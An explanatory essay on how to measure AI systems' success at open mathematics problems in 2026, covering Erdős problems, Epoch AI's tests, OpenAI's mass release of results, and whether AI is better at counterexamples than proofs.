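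A short statement gives little hint of which tools will solve the problem, and they may lie in a branch of mathematics that specialists on the question seldom read. Problems whose tools are scattered through the literature suit a system trained on most of it. Howlett reports that the models in First Proof were particularly good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques in new places. In May 2026, OpenAI's model settled the unit distance problem in only 18 pages, but it relied on a deep theorem that others had already proved.

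Bloom's list also helped by giving companies and hobbyists hundreds of clearly stated problems in one place, so AI systems attempted these problems far more often than most. Some of the successes reflect the number of attempts, but a count of solved problems can't show what share.

### Erdős problems with a denominator

Google DeepMind tested its AlphaProof Nexus system on two fixed lists of open problems. It solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers (8.9%). Its success rate was three and a half times as high on the second list, although the problems on both lists can be stated briefly.

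Since Erdős problems vary so much, Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the unsolved ones that were both important and difficult. Bloom chose 68, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Epoch AI then gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Only a Lean proof or disproof counted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 2.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

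Epoch AI ran Astra again with larger budgets and several set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, which brought the total to five, or 7.4%.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
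| The other 63 | None | 0 of 172 | |

The repeated attempts help separate jaggedness from luck. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If that had been its chance on every problem, it would have solved about 13 different problems at least once, and it would almost never have solved any problem six times out of six. Instead it solved two problems every time and failed on 63 every time. A user who knew only the average would be badly wrong about problem 74 and probably too hopeful about most of the others. Bloom selected all 68 problems as hard for people, so Astra's results were uneven even among problems that an expert had put in the same class.

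The table also shows that the cost of a successful attempt understates the cost of a solution. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 per problem solved. OpenAI's figure of less than $2,000 per result in the summer also leaves out the cost of any failed attempts.

The test may understate Astra's ability because Astra had to write its proof in Lean as well as find it. Writing a proof in Lean can be an enormous project. A Lean version of the 18-page unit distance proof ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library did not yet include the deep theorem the proof relies on. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test.

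Bloom also chose only problems that were still open, so the list left out any that AI had already solved. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of the same calibre by August. Including them would put the share solved by AI systems of all kinds at between 8 of 71 and 10 of 73, or 11–14%. The same effect will bias any test on open problems. As AI solves the problems that are easiest for it, the remaining set becomes harder for it, so the success rate may fall even while the systems improve.

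### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's other collection of unsolved questions, FrontierMath: Open Problems, also records how much each one matters. The mathematicians who contribute them place each problem in one of four tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the announcement of a pilot version with 14 problems, gives an example from each tier:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Build networks that improve a known bound in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any large enough network |
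| Solid result | Construct a family of surfaces of a certain kind with as many singular points as desired |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a particular group, M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | Find a method to decide whether a knot comes undone if its string may pass through itself once |

The contributors also estimated how hard the problems are for people. The number of mathematicians who had seriously tried a problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Guesses of how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of success ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, although many contributors thought such guesses might be no better than noise.

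Every problem comes with a program that can check a proposed answer. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can check a proposed grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but nobody knew how to construct one.

Epoch AI had expanded the collection to 50 problems by the end of July 2026, and two teams each solved a well-known one in August. One team, made up of three people and Claude, found the Hadamard matrix, and Epoch AI provisionally counted that problem as solved by AI. The other team solved the M₂₃ problem, but its members said they couldn't draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, so Epoch AI counted it as solved by people. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not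 have solved without AI. It now suggests counting these as solved by AI in any analysis that needs a yes-or-no answer. Changing the rule for assigning credit can therefore change AI's success rate even when no more problems are solved.

The denominator also changes, because Epoch AI has removed at least five problems. It dropped two, including the knot question, because their checking programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. It dropped a third because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check existed, and a fourth because the problem wasn't notable enough. In March it had removed another, for which AI had generated a solution, after concluding that no solution would be publishable in its own right. That may have been the right decision, but it took a success out of the record. If problems look less important once AI has solved them,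 removing them afterwards could systematically lower AI's score.

With a few successes among 50 problems, we can't reliably estimate a separate success rate for each tier, let alone for each field within a tier. The collection is more useful as a record of the most important kind of problem AI has solved so far.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released many more results at once than any earlier test had produced. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted the papers into 372 groups and said it had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), one AI agent with one prompt produced almost every result.

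Dividing 372 results by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%, but this counts partial progress as success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

| Outcome | Share of the 372 | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 63% | 234 | 5.9% |
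| Special cases solved | 27% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 10% | 37 | 0.9% |
| No reported result | | 3,628 | 90.7% |

The model fully solved about one problem in 17. The exact rate is uncertain because OpenAI gave only a round number for the total. The rate would be 6.7% if there were 3,500 problems and 5.2% if there were 4,500.

Errors in the proofs affect the success rate less. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts (about 42%) in Lean. Within two days the company had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues, who count 14 repairs, consider this normal for research at this level. Even if one in ten of the full solutions were wrong beyond repair, the success rate would fall only from 5.9% to 5.3%.

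The model doesn't seem to have done worse on important problems. Leech and colleagues found that the results included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model succeeded on 18% of them and produced some kind of result on only 8% of the other 3,500. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have posed only some of the 500 and AI systems may overrate the importance of problems that AI can solve.

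OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at between $100 and $1,000. One of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

These figures again cover only the successes. If each failure cost as much as a success, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Failures may well have cost more. In Epoch AI's test, successful attempts could stop early, while all the unsuccessful ones used up their budget.

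### How one model could score 45% and 9%

Leech and colleagues compare the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A different choice of problems could produce a fall that large even if the earlier number was right and the model had not become worse.

Suppose that every open problem is either within the model's reach, so that it succeeds 60% of the time, or out of reach, so that it succeeds 2% of the time. If a share q of the problems on a list are within reach, the overall rate is

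0.02 + 0.58q

For a model with the same abilities, this gives a success rate of 45% when 74% of the problems are within reach and 9.3% when about 13% are. A team that picks questions it considers promising could easily assemble the first list, while one that collects every open problem it can find might end up with the second.

The numbers 60% and 2% are invented, but Astra's attempts at Bloom's problems suggest that such a split is realistic. The model solved a few of the problems reliably and never solved most of them. When abilities are this uneven, a success rate depends as much on which problems are on the list as on the model.

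Other differences could have added to the gap. The 45% and 9.3% rates may reflect different standards for counting partial progress, and the two efforts may have used different amounts of computing per problem. OpenAI may also have solved the easiest questions first, leaving harder ones for October.

The choice of problems also explains why the results of First Proof and OpenAI's October release don't contradict each other. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a weaker model than the one OpenAI used in October, got a passing grade on half of the problems in First Proof. Mathematicians had recently solved those problems with short proofs, often in days or weeks. Many of the 4,000 problems may need proofs that are hundreds of pages long or methods that don't exist yet, and some may have no proof.

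### Comparing fields fairly

The October papers range from number theory and algebraic geometry to topology and mathematical physics. To see which fields the model is strong in, one would divide the number of problems it solved in each field by the number OpenAI posed there. The fields would also need a similar mix of easy and hard problems. Number theory has many famous questions that generations of experts have tried to solve, while a newer field may have many that one person wrote down last year and nobody has tried. The model could have a higher success rate in the newer field just because more easy problems remained there.

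Automatic checking introduces another bias. Epoch AI found most of its first problems in combinatorics and number theory, since problems in those fields can often be solved by finding a concrete object that a program can test. It warns that AI may be unusually good at such problems, in which case success on them would not carry over to the rest of mathematics. It decided against using Lean for that collection partly because many subfields' basic definitions and theorems had not yet been written in Lean. A model working in those subfields has to supply these before it can write its own proof, so a test that accepts only Lean proofs will understate its ability there.

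That second bias may be shrinking. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series on mathematics and AI, reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them from prose into a language such as Lean, is changing mathematics. As this translation gets easier, tests that rely on Lean will be able to include more fields on equal terms.

Human referees can judge a proof in any field, but they are scarce. First Proof needed 30 of them for ten problems. To reliably distinguish a 5% success rate in one field from a 10% rate in another, a tester would need about 430 problems from each. None of the public tests has nearly that many. OpenAI's 4,000 problems would be just about enough to compare nine fields if they were evenly divided. The list of problems its model failed to solve is therefore as valuable for this purpose as the 372 results.

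## Whether AI is better at counterexamples than at proofs

Open problems also differ in what it takes to settle them. A proof of a general statement has to cover every case, while a single counterexample is enough to refute it. By August 2026, AI seemed to be much better at finding counterexamples. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that the most famous problems LLMs had solved almost all had answers of this kind, and named four:

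| Problem | Question | What AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Is a square grid close to the best way to place points so that many pairs are exactly 1 apart? | Much better arrangements of very many points |
| Jacobian conjecture | Does every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant have a polynomial inverse? | A map that has none |
| Sofic groups | Can rearrangements of finite sets imitate every group as closely as we like? | A group that they can't imitate |
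| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | How many dots can we join with lines in k colours without making a one-colour triangle? | Colourings for far more dots than many people expected |

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse of the same kind, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches a tiny region around each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has an inverse of the same kind. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) notes that the counterexample was hard to find but quick to check. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points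 to the same place.

A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that we can combine and undo. In August, OpenAI's model found the first known group that isn't sofic. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen calls this group simple and easy to describe (Yuen, 2026).

### The unit distance result

In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four others exactly 1 away. Counting each pair once, n points make about 2n pairs. A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are 1 apart when they are separated by five steps along one axis, or by three along one and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. If the spacing is 1/√325, each has 24 partners, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways (1 +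 324, 36 + 289 and 100 + 225).

With more points and finer grids, the number of partners grows without limit, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He proposed that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. Perhaps most experts believed this, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026).

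In May 2026, OpenAI's model proved that for infinitely many n there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to a summary of OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026). For a million points, n^0.014 is about 1.2, so this guarantee is worse than what a grid achieves. But δ doesn't shrink as n grows, so the new arrangements eventually beat the grid by an arbitrarily large factor.

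The construction extends the idea behind the finer grids. If we treat points as complex numbers, the step of three along and four up in the grid with spacing 1/5 is the number 3/5 + 4i/5, which has length 1 and denominator 5. A large set of such numbers with a bounded denominator produces many pairs. The model looked for them in number fields, which are larger systems of numbers. The number of pairs falls as a quantity called the root discriminant rises, which can happen in larger fields. The model therefore took its fields from an infinite class field tower, a sequence of ever larger fields in which the root discriminant stays bounded. Alon and colleagues write that using number fields to build a counterexample was not an altogether new idea, but that making it work was subtle.

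### The Ramsey result

Suppose we draw some dots, join every pair with a line and give each line one of k colours. We want to avoid a triangle whose three sides have the same colour. With two colours, we can avoid one with five dots by making the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue, but with six dots a one-colour triangle is unavoidable.

With more colours, we can build large colourings from small ones. If we take two copies of a colouring that works and join them with lines in a new colour, no new one-colour triangle appears. Each extra colour therefore doubles the number of dots, so k colours are enough for 2^k dots. We can do better by joining five copies in the pattern of the pentagon, using two new colours. Every two extra colours then multiply the number of dots by five, so ten colours are enough for 5⁵ = 3,125 dots instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

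Both methods multiply the number of dots by a fixed amount per colour, on average. Many mathematicians thought the true maximum also grew exponentially, staying below c^k for some fixed c. OpenAI's model proved it grows faster than any such exponential. Gowers, who had worked on the problem long before, hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

### What else AI had proved by August

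OpenAI published the non-sofic group and the Ramsey bound on 1 August as part of a set of ten results. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts ran to 249 pages and that all ten results came with Lean proofs. Going by OpenAI's one-line descriptions, most were general theorems:

| Kind of result | August results |
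|---|---|
| Example or counterexample | A non-sofic group; a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, also about groups; the Ramsey bound |
| General theorem | Limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space; limits on the size of error-correcting codes; a minimum size for formulas that compute the permanent (a relative of the determinant); a theorem on repeated two-player quantum games; the hardness of approximating the closest point in a lattice; the largest volume of certain convex shapes |
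| Direction not given | Results on two conjectures about networks that avoid given patterns |

Before Gowers wrote, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open for more than 50 years, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The conjecture says that if every link in a network lies on some closed loop, then the network has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. For example, the loops around the four triangular faces of a tetrahedron use each of its six edges twice.

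Gowers acknowledges that LLMs can also prove difficult general statements. The narrower claim that needed explaining was that the strongest results mathematicians would call theorems had mostly not reached the level of the strongest counterexamples.

### Why logical form doesn't settle the matter

To test the hypothesis, we need to know which results count as counterexamples. The obvious definition, an object that lacks a property every object of its type was supposed to have, is too broad. Gowers shows this by comparing two theorems with almost the same logical form.

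In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. (Gowers leaves out the word "odd", which the theorem needs.) In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved a result about normed spaces, which are spaces with a rule for measuring length. We can picture a normed space as the shape made up of all points within distance 1 of the centre. In two dimensions, the usual rule gives a disc, and other rules give squares or hexagons.

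The Banach–Mazur distance d between two such spaces measures how different their shapes are. Stretch and turn the first shape so that it fits inside the second, then enlarge it until it covers the second. The smallest enlargement that can work is d. For a disc and a square, it is √2. A theorem by Fritz John says that every n-dimensional space is within √n of the one with the usual rule, so two spaces can't be more than √n × √n = n apart. Gluskin showed that some pairs come within a constant factor of this limit. In symbols, the two theorems are:

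Vinogradov: ∃N ∀ odd n ≥ N ∃ primes p₁, p₂, p₃ such that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n

Gluskin: ∃c > 0 ∀n ∃ n-dimensional spaces X, Y such that d(X, Y) ≥ cn

Here ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". In both statements, there is a number such that, for every n in some range, certain objects exist, but mathematicians regard Vinogradov's result as a general theorem and Gluskin's as an example. By the obvious definition, Vinogradov's N would be a counterexample to the claim that infinitely many odd numbers are not the sum of three primes, but nobody thinks of it that way.

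According to Gowers, the difference is in what makes each problem hard. Vinogradov had to make three primes add up to exactly the n he was given. Gluskin could easily choose spaces of dimension n, but had to find two that were far apart.

We can also rewrite many statements from one form into the other. "For every x there is a suitable y" means much the same as "there is a recipe that turns each x into a suitable y". One of OpenAI's October results, which Fortnow (2026) lists in *OpenAI Math Collection*, can be stated naturally in both forms. It says that if we colour the whole plane with five colours, some two points exactly 1 apart must have the same colour. This is a statement about every possible colouring, but a theorem from 1951 implies that, if it is true, some finite set of points already needs more than five colours to avoid such a pair. For example, the corners of an equilateral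 triangle with sides of length 1 are enough to rule out two colours.

Gowers has a broader objection to the idea that AI has a special talent for existence statements. Even when mathematicians want to prove a general theorem, they spend much of their time on existence problems. They may need to find a stronger statement that is easier to prove by induction, or an intermediate property that follows from the assumptions and implies the conclusion. A system that was good at all existence problems should therefore be good at proofs too.

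### Examples that nobody had ruled out

Gowers also distinguishes counterexamples, which refute something people had good reason to believe, from other examples. By this standard, the non-sofic group is only an example. Researchers had already suggested several ways to construct one, and Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed every group was sofic. OpenAI nevertheless called that part of its paper a counterexample.

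The Ramsey bound was a counterexample for mathematicians who expected exponential growth, but Gowers had weakly expected the opposite, and his own attempts had gone in the right direction. So only two of the four famous results, those on unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture, were clearly counterexamples.

So the fact that a result is a counterexample probably doesn't explain why AI could find it. Whether a result counts as a counterexample depends on what people believed beforehand, and the mathematical object is the same either way. But if nearly everyone believes a conjecture, few people will spend years trying to refute it, so a counterexample may be easier to find than the problem's age suggests. That could help explain the unit distance result, but not the Ramsey bound, since Gowers had looked for the right kind of object and not found it.

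### Eight ways to find an example

Gowers's own explanation depends on how mathematicians search. The post lists eight methods, without claiming that the list is complete, and suggests that four of them suit LLMs particularly well:

| Method | How it works | Fit with LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Try standard examples one after another | Good |
| Standard constructions | Combine basic examples, for instance through products or limits | Not discussed |
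| Choosing later | Start proving that an unspecified object works, and let each step narrow down what it must be | Needs judgement |
| Proving the opposite | Try to prove that no such object exists, and use the obstacles as clues | Needs judgement |
| Successive approximation | Make a guess, work out what is wrong with it and adjust it | Needs judgement |
| Just do it | Build the object in stages, meeting one more requirement at each stage | Good |
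| Random choice | Show that an object chosen at random has some chance of working | Good |
| Generic choice | Show that the objects that fail are a negligible part of the whole | Good |

Broad knowledge and speed are useful for testing standard examples. Just-do-it arguments follow a pattern that appears often in the literature, so an LLM's training data probably contains many of them.

Random choice can prove that an object exists without producing it. Suppose we join every pair of 100 dots with a red or blue line and want no group of ten dots to have all its lines in one colour. Ten dots have 45 lines between them, so if we choose each colour by tossing a coin, the chance that a particular group is all one colour is 2/2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion. There are about 17.3 trillion groups of ten, so the expected number of one-colour groups is about 0.98. Since this is below 1, at least one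 colouring must have none. Gluskin likewise built both spaces from random points and showed that they were very likely to be far apart. Gowers adds that this method suits LLMs less well when the probability calculation itself needs a new idea.

The three methods marked "needs judgement" work only if the searcher can tell whether an attempt is making progress, and Gowers thought that people might still have an advantage there. LLMs have wide knowledge and can make many attempts, which helps with some ways of finding examples and also with some proofs. These strengths, rather than an affinity for existence statements, explain LLMs' results with counterexamples.

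The evidence for this was informal. Gowers cites experts who were often amazed by a solution at first but then decided that its approach was not very new, and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. The post does not identify which of the eight methods produced each of the four famous results. A more direct test would do this for many AI results and compare them with results by people.

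The simplest version of the explanation, that AI guesses until something works, fits some results better than others. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes a counterexample as needing one object and "permission to keep guessing until you have it". That may fairly describe the Jacobian conjecture, where each guess is easy to test. But some other counterexamples contain difficult general proofs. For unit distances, the model had to prove something about infinitely many sets of points, and for the Ramsey problem it had to handle every sufficiently large number of colours. To show that its group was not sofic, it had to rule out every way of imitating the group closely with finite sets.

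### What AI proved after August

Gowers expected the post to become a record of how things stood in early August, and the evidence did change quickly. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, and they describe most of the others as general proofs. The exact percentage depends on what counts as a counterexample, for the reasons Gowers gives, but counterexamples would still be a minority even if the true number were twice as high.

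The share also seems to vary by field. In Fortnow's list, at least seven of the 37 groups of papers in combinatorics have titles indicating that a conjecture or expected rule fails, including one about how some nine-dimensional shapes cannot be cut into ten smaller pieces of a certain kind. None of the 40 groups in theoretical computer science has such a title. Titles are a crude measure, since a paper whose title only names a conjecture may prove or disprove it.

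The most famous results were no longer mainly counterexamples either. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) singles out the October proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" as one that stunned leading mathematicians. This general theorem rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been. The full Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's AI helped to prove in November, is also a universal statement. The September result on the Navier–Stokes equations is an existence claim, that some smooth outside force makes these equations of fluid flow break down. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, describes it as a finite-time blow-up with forcing.

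Other results show why we should separate the form of an answer from whether it surprised people. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations, and many computer scientists believed that the best possible exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can do better. Refuting the popular belief required a proof about every possible method, so no single counterexample could have done it.

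The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve in the worst case, so a faster algorithm is enough to refute it. OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October, according to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026).

By late November, there were results of every combination:

| | Most experts expected it | Experts were divided | Most experts expected the opposite |
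|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Non-sofic group; Ramsey bound | Unit distances; failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| General theorem | Riemann hypothesis; VP ≠ VNP | Unique Games Conjecture | Matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 |

(People working with Claude found the Hadamard matrix. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic both produced proofs. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Many of the conjecture's own specialists had doubted it, as Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, recalls.)

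### The Fourier transform in both directions

The best comparison between finding an example and proving a general theorem comes from one problem that required both. The discrete Fourier transform turns n samples of a signal into n frequency components, each a weighted sum of all the samples. Calculating them separately takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes only about n log n because it reuses intermediate sums.

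The same trick is easier to see in the closely related Walsh–Hadamard transform. For four numbers a, b, c and d, it requires

a + b + c + d,  a − b + c − d,  a + b − c − d  and  a − b − c + d

Calculating each of these separately takes 12 additions and subtractions. If we first calculate a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d, each answer takes only one more step, so the total is eight.

In October, OpenAI's model found a method that takes fewer than n log n steps, but it reduced the power of the logarithm only from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. Even if the methods were otherwise identical, this would save roughly one operation in three trillion on a million samples. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) therefore describes the old method as beaten only in a very theoretical sense.

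On 24 November, OpenAI released a much stronger answer, which Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains. It concerns linear circuits, which consist of gates that each multiply two earlier values by fixed weights and add the results. The cost is the number of gates. The paper proves two bounds, up to constant factors:

- n (log n)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough, for any ε above zero.
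- At least n √(log n) gates are necessary.

With a million samples, log n is roughly 20 and √(log n) roughly 4.5, so the saving could be at most a factor of four or five, even ignoring constants. Real programs won't benefit soon, because the model doesn't count the time spent moving data and allows weights that would cause large rounding errors.

The first bound requires an example of a small enough circuit. The model starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, written as a product of many simple operations. A polynomial can predict almost all the results, and its degree grows only like the square root of the number of operations. A separate step corrects the few results it gets wrong.

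The second bound is a theorem about every possible circuit. Earlier proofs had to restrict the circuits. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 bound, for example, allowed no weight larger than 1 in absolute value. The new proof shows that any small circuit would let us split the matrix of the transform into a low-rank (highly repetitive) part and a part with few nonzero entries. It then shows that the matrix can't be split this way unless the circuit has about n √(log n) gates. The lower bound surprised Aaronson more than the faster method did.

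OpenAI formalized both bounds in Lean. Within a day, a blogger rebuilt the formal proof on a home computer, which took about four hours. The blogger also confirmed that the checker rejected a version with the exponent changed to 1/3.

Both bounds concern the same transform, so differences in field or fame can't explain a difference in success. If AI could only find examples, it might have improved on the October method, but it wouldn't have proved how good such methods can get. However, for both the Fourier transform and matrix multiplication, the first AI results were better methods, and the lower bounds came about seven weeks later, so examples may have come within reach a little earlier than general theorems of similar importance.

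### Famous results and success rates

The hypothesis that AI is better at counterexamples than at proofs was largely right about the most famous results up to August 2026, if examples count as counterexamples. It was already wrong about the August release as a whole, and it no longer describes the most famous results.

The early pattern may partly reflect what makes a result famous. Counterexamples are surprising, and surprising results attract attention. Suppose AI solves 100 problems, 20 with counterexamples and 80 with proofs. If one counterexample in four becomes famous but only one proof in 40, there will be five famous counterexamples and two famous proofs. Counterexamples will make up 71% of the famous results but only 20% of all results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could escape this bias because the problem is already famous.

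None of these shares is a success rate. To compare success rates, we would need to know how many of the roughly 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October effort had a counterexample to find. The table shows how much the answer depends on that number, using the 78 counterexamples and counting the other 294 results as successes of the other kind:

| Share of the 4,000 with a counterexample | Success rate on those | Success rate on the rest |
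|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| 21% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 6.5% | 10.5% |

The model was better at finding counterexamples than at everything else if fewer than 21% of the problems had one, and worse if more did. Nobody knows which is true, because about 3,600 of the problems remain unsolved.

Epoch AI's test on 68 Erdős problems has the same limitation. GPT-6 Astra disproved two conjectures and proved three. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts at the disproofs and six of ten at the proofs. Those numbers are too small to show a difference, and they leave out the 63 problems whose answers are unknown. A fairer test would use questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published, as First Proof does. The organisers could choose equal numbers of true and false statements of similar difficulty, and ask the models to prove or disprove each without telling them whether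 it was true.

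## Applying known methods and creating new theory

Some mathematical problems can be solved by combining existing techniques in the right way. Others seem to need theory building, which means creating new concepts and methods. In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results had so far consisted of applying known techniques, and that developing new theory "from whole cloth" to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. It did not sort its own open problems by whether they need new theory, because nobody can tell until someone has solved them.

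In August, Gowers guessed that LLMs are better than people at problems best solved by trying many ideas, none of them especially novel, until one works, and that people are better, for the moment, at problems that require thinking more and more deeply until a surprising, conceptual argument appears. Gowers expected AI to catch up, probably quite soon, but thought this obstacle might be harder to overcome than earlier ones.

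One of the two claims could be false and the other true. For example, a system with excellent judgement about where to search might solve every famous problem with known techniques, which would refute Gowers's guess even if the system never built a theory.

### How much pruning saves

Gowers's argument depends on how fast the search tree of possible proof steps grows. Suppose there are ten things to try at each step and the proof takes 20 steps. Then there are 10²⁰ possible paths. If a searcher can drop some of the ten branches at each step without losing the right one, the number falls dramatically:

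| Branches kept at each step | Paths of 10 steps | Paths of 20 steps | Time for 20 steps, at a million paths a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |
| 5 | 9.8 million | 95 trillion | 3 years |
| 3 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1 second |

Speed is a weak substitute for pruning. Suppose each step of a search offers ten branches. A mathematician who keeps two of them and has time to examine about 1,000 paths can search ten steps deep, while a machine that keeps all ten and can examine a billion paths gets only nine steps deep.

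Pruning is risky, though, because the searcher may drop the right branch. Suppose a searcher keeps k of the b branches at each of d steps, and the right one survives each step with probability r. One search covers k^d paths and succeeds with probability r^d. If the searcher starts afresh after each failure, the expected number of paths for one success is

k^d / r^d = (k/r)^d

Someone who prunes at random keeps the right branch with probability k/b, so the formula gives b^d and the pruning saves nothing. But if a searcher keeps five branches out of ten and the right one survives 60% of the time instead of 50%, a 20-step search is about 38 times shorter (1.2²⁰), and a 100-step search is about 83 million times shorter. A small improvement in a model's judgement could therefore bring many more problems within reach at once.

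Real searches can be shorter than this. A searcher who finds and proves the right intermediate statement halfway along needs only two searches of ten steps, or 20 billion paths in total, which would take the machine in the table under six hours. A searcher who knows the literature can also use a powerful theorem in one step instead of rediscovering its proof.

### Why training might not teach judgement

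Gowers calls this judgement "nose", and gives two reasons why LLMs might not acquire it. First, published proofs leave out the dead ends, so a model that learns from them sees few examples of good and bad directions. People don't see many either, but they learn by doing research. Second, a system with broad knowledge and great speed has less need to prune its search. It could succeed for a while with methods that would be hopelessly inefficient for a person, until it reached problems whose search trees were too large.

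Gowers had seen signs of this weakness in ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. When it failed to solve an open problem, it often responded with a claimed reduction to a narrower question. These reductions seemed promising at first, but no longer did after five of them had led to no obvious progress.

Neither reason is decisive. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, which is a kind of learning by doing. If each attempt has limited computing, a model that wastes it on dead ends will earn fewer rewards. Gowers suggests going further by penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature.

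It is hard to test whether a model has this judgement, because an idea that looks like the product of deep thought may come from a paper in its training data. Gowers therefore proposes giving carefully chosen problems to weaker models trained on less of the mathematical literature. One version would be to train a model only on text from before 2016 and ask it to solve the cap-set problem.

### The cap-set test

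Gowers would be confident that AI had cleared the hurdle if it produced a proof as surprising as the solution of the cap-set problem. The card game Set is a small example of this problem. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three values, so there are 3⁴ = 81 cards. Three cards make a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. The cap-set problem is to determine how fast this maximum grows as the number of features increases.

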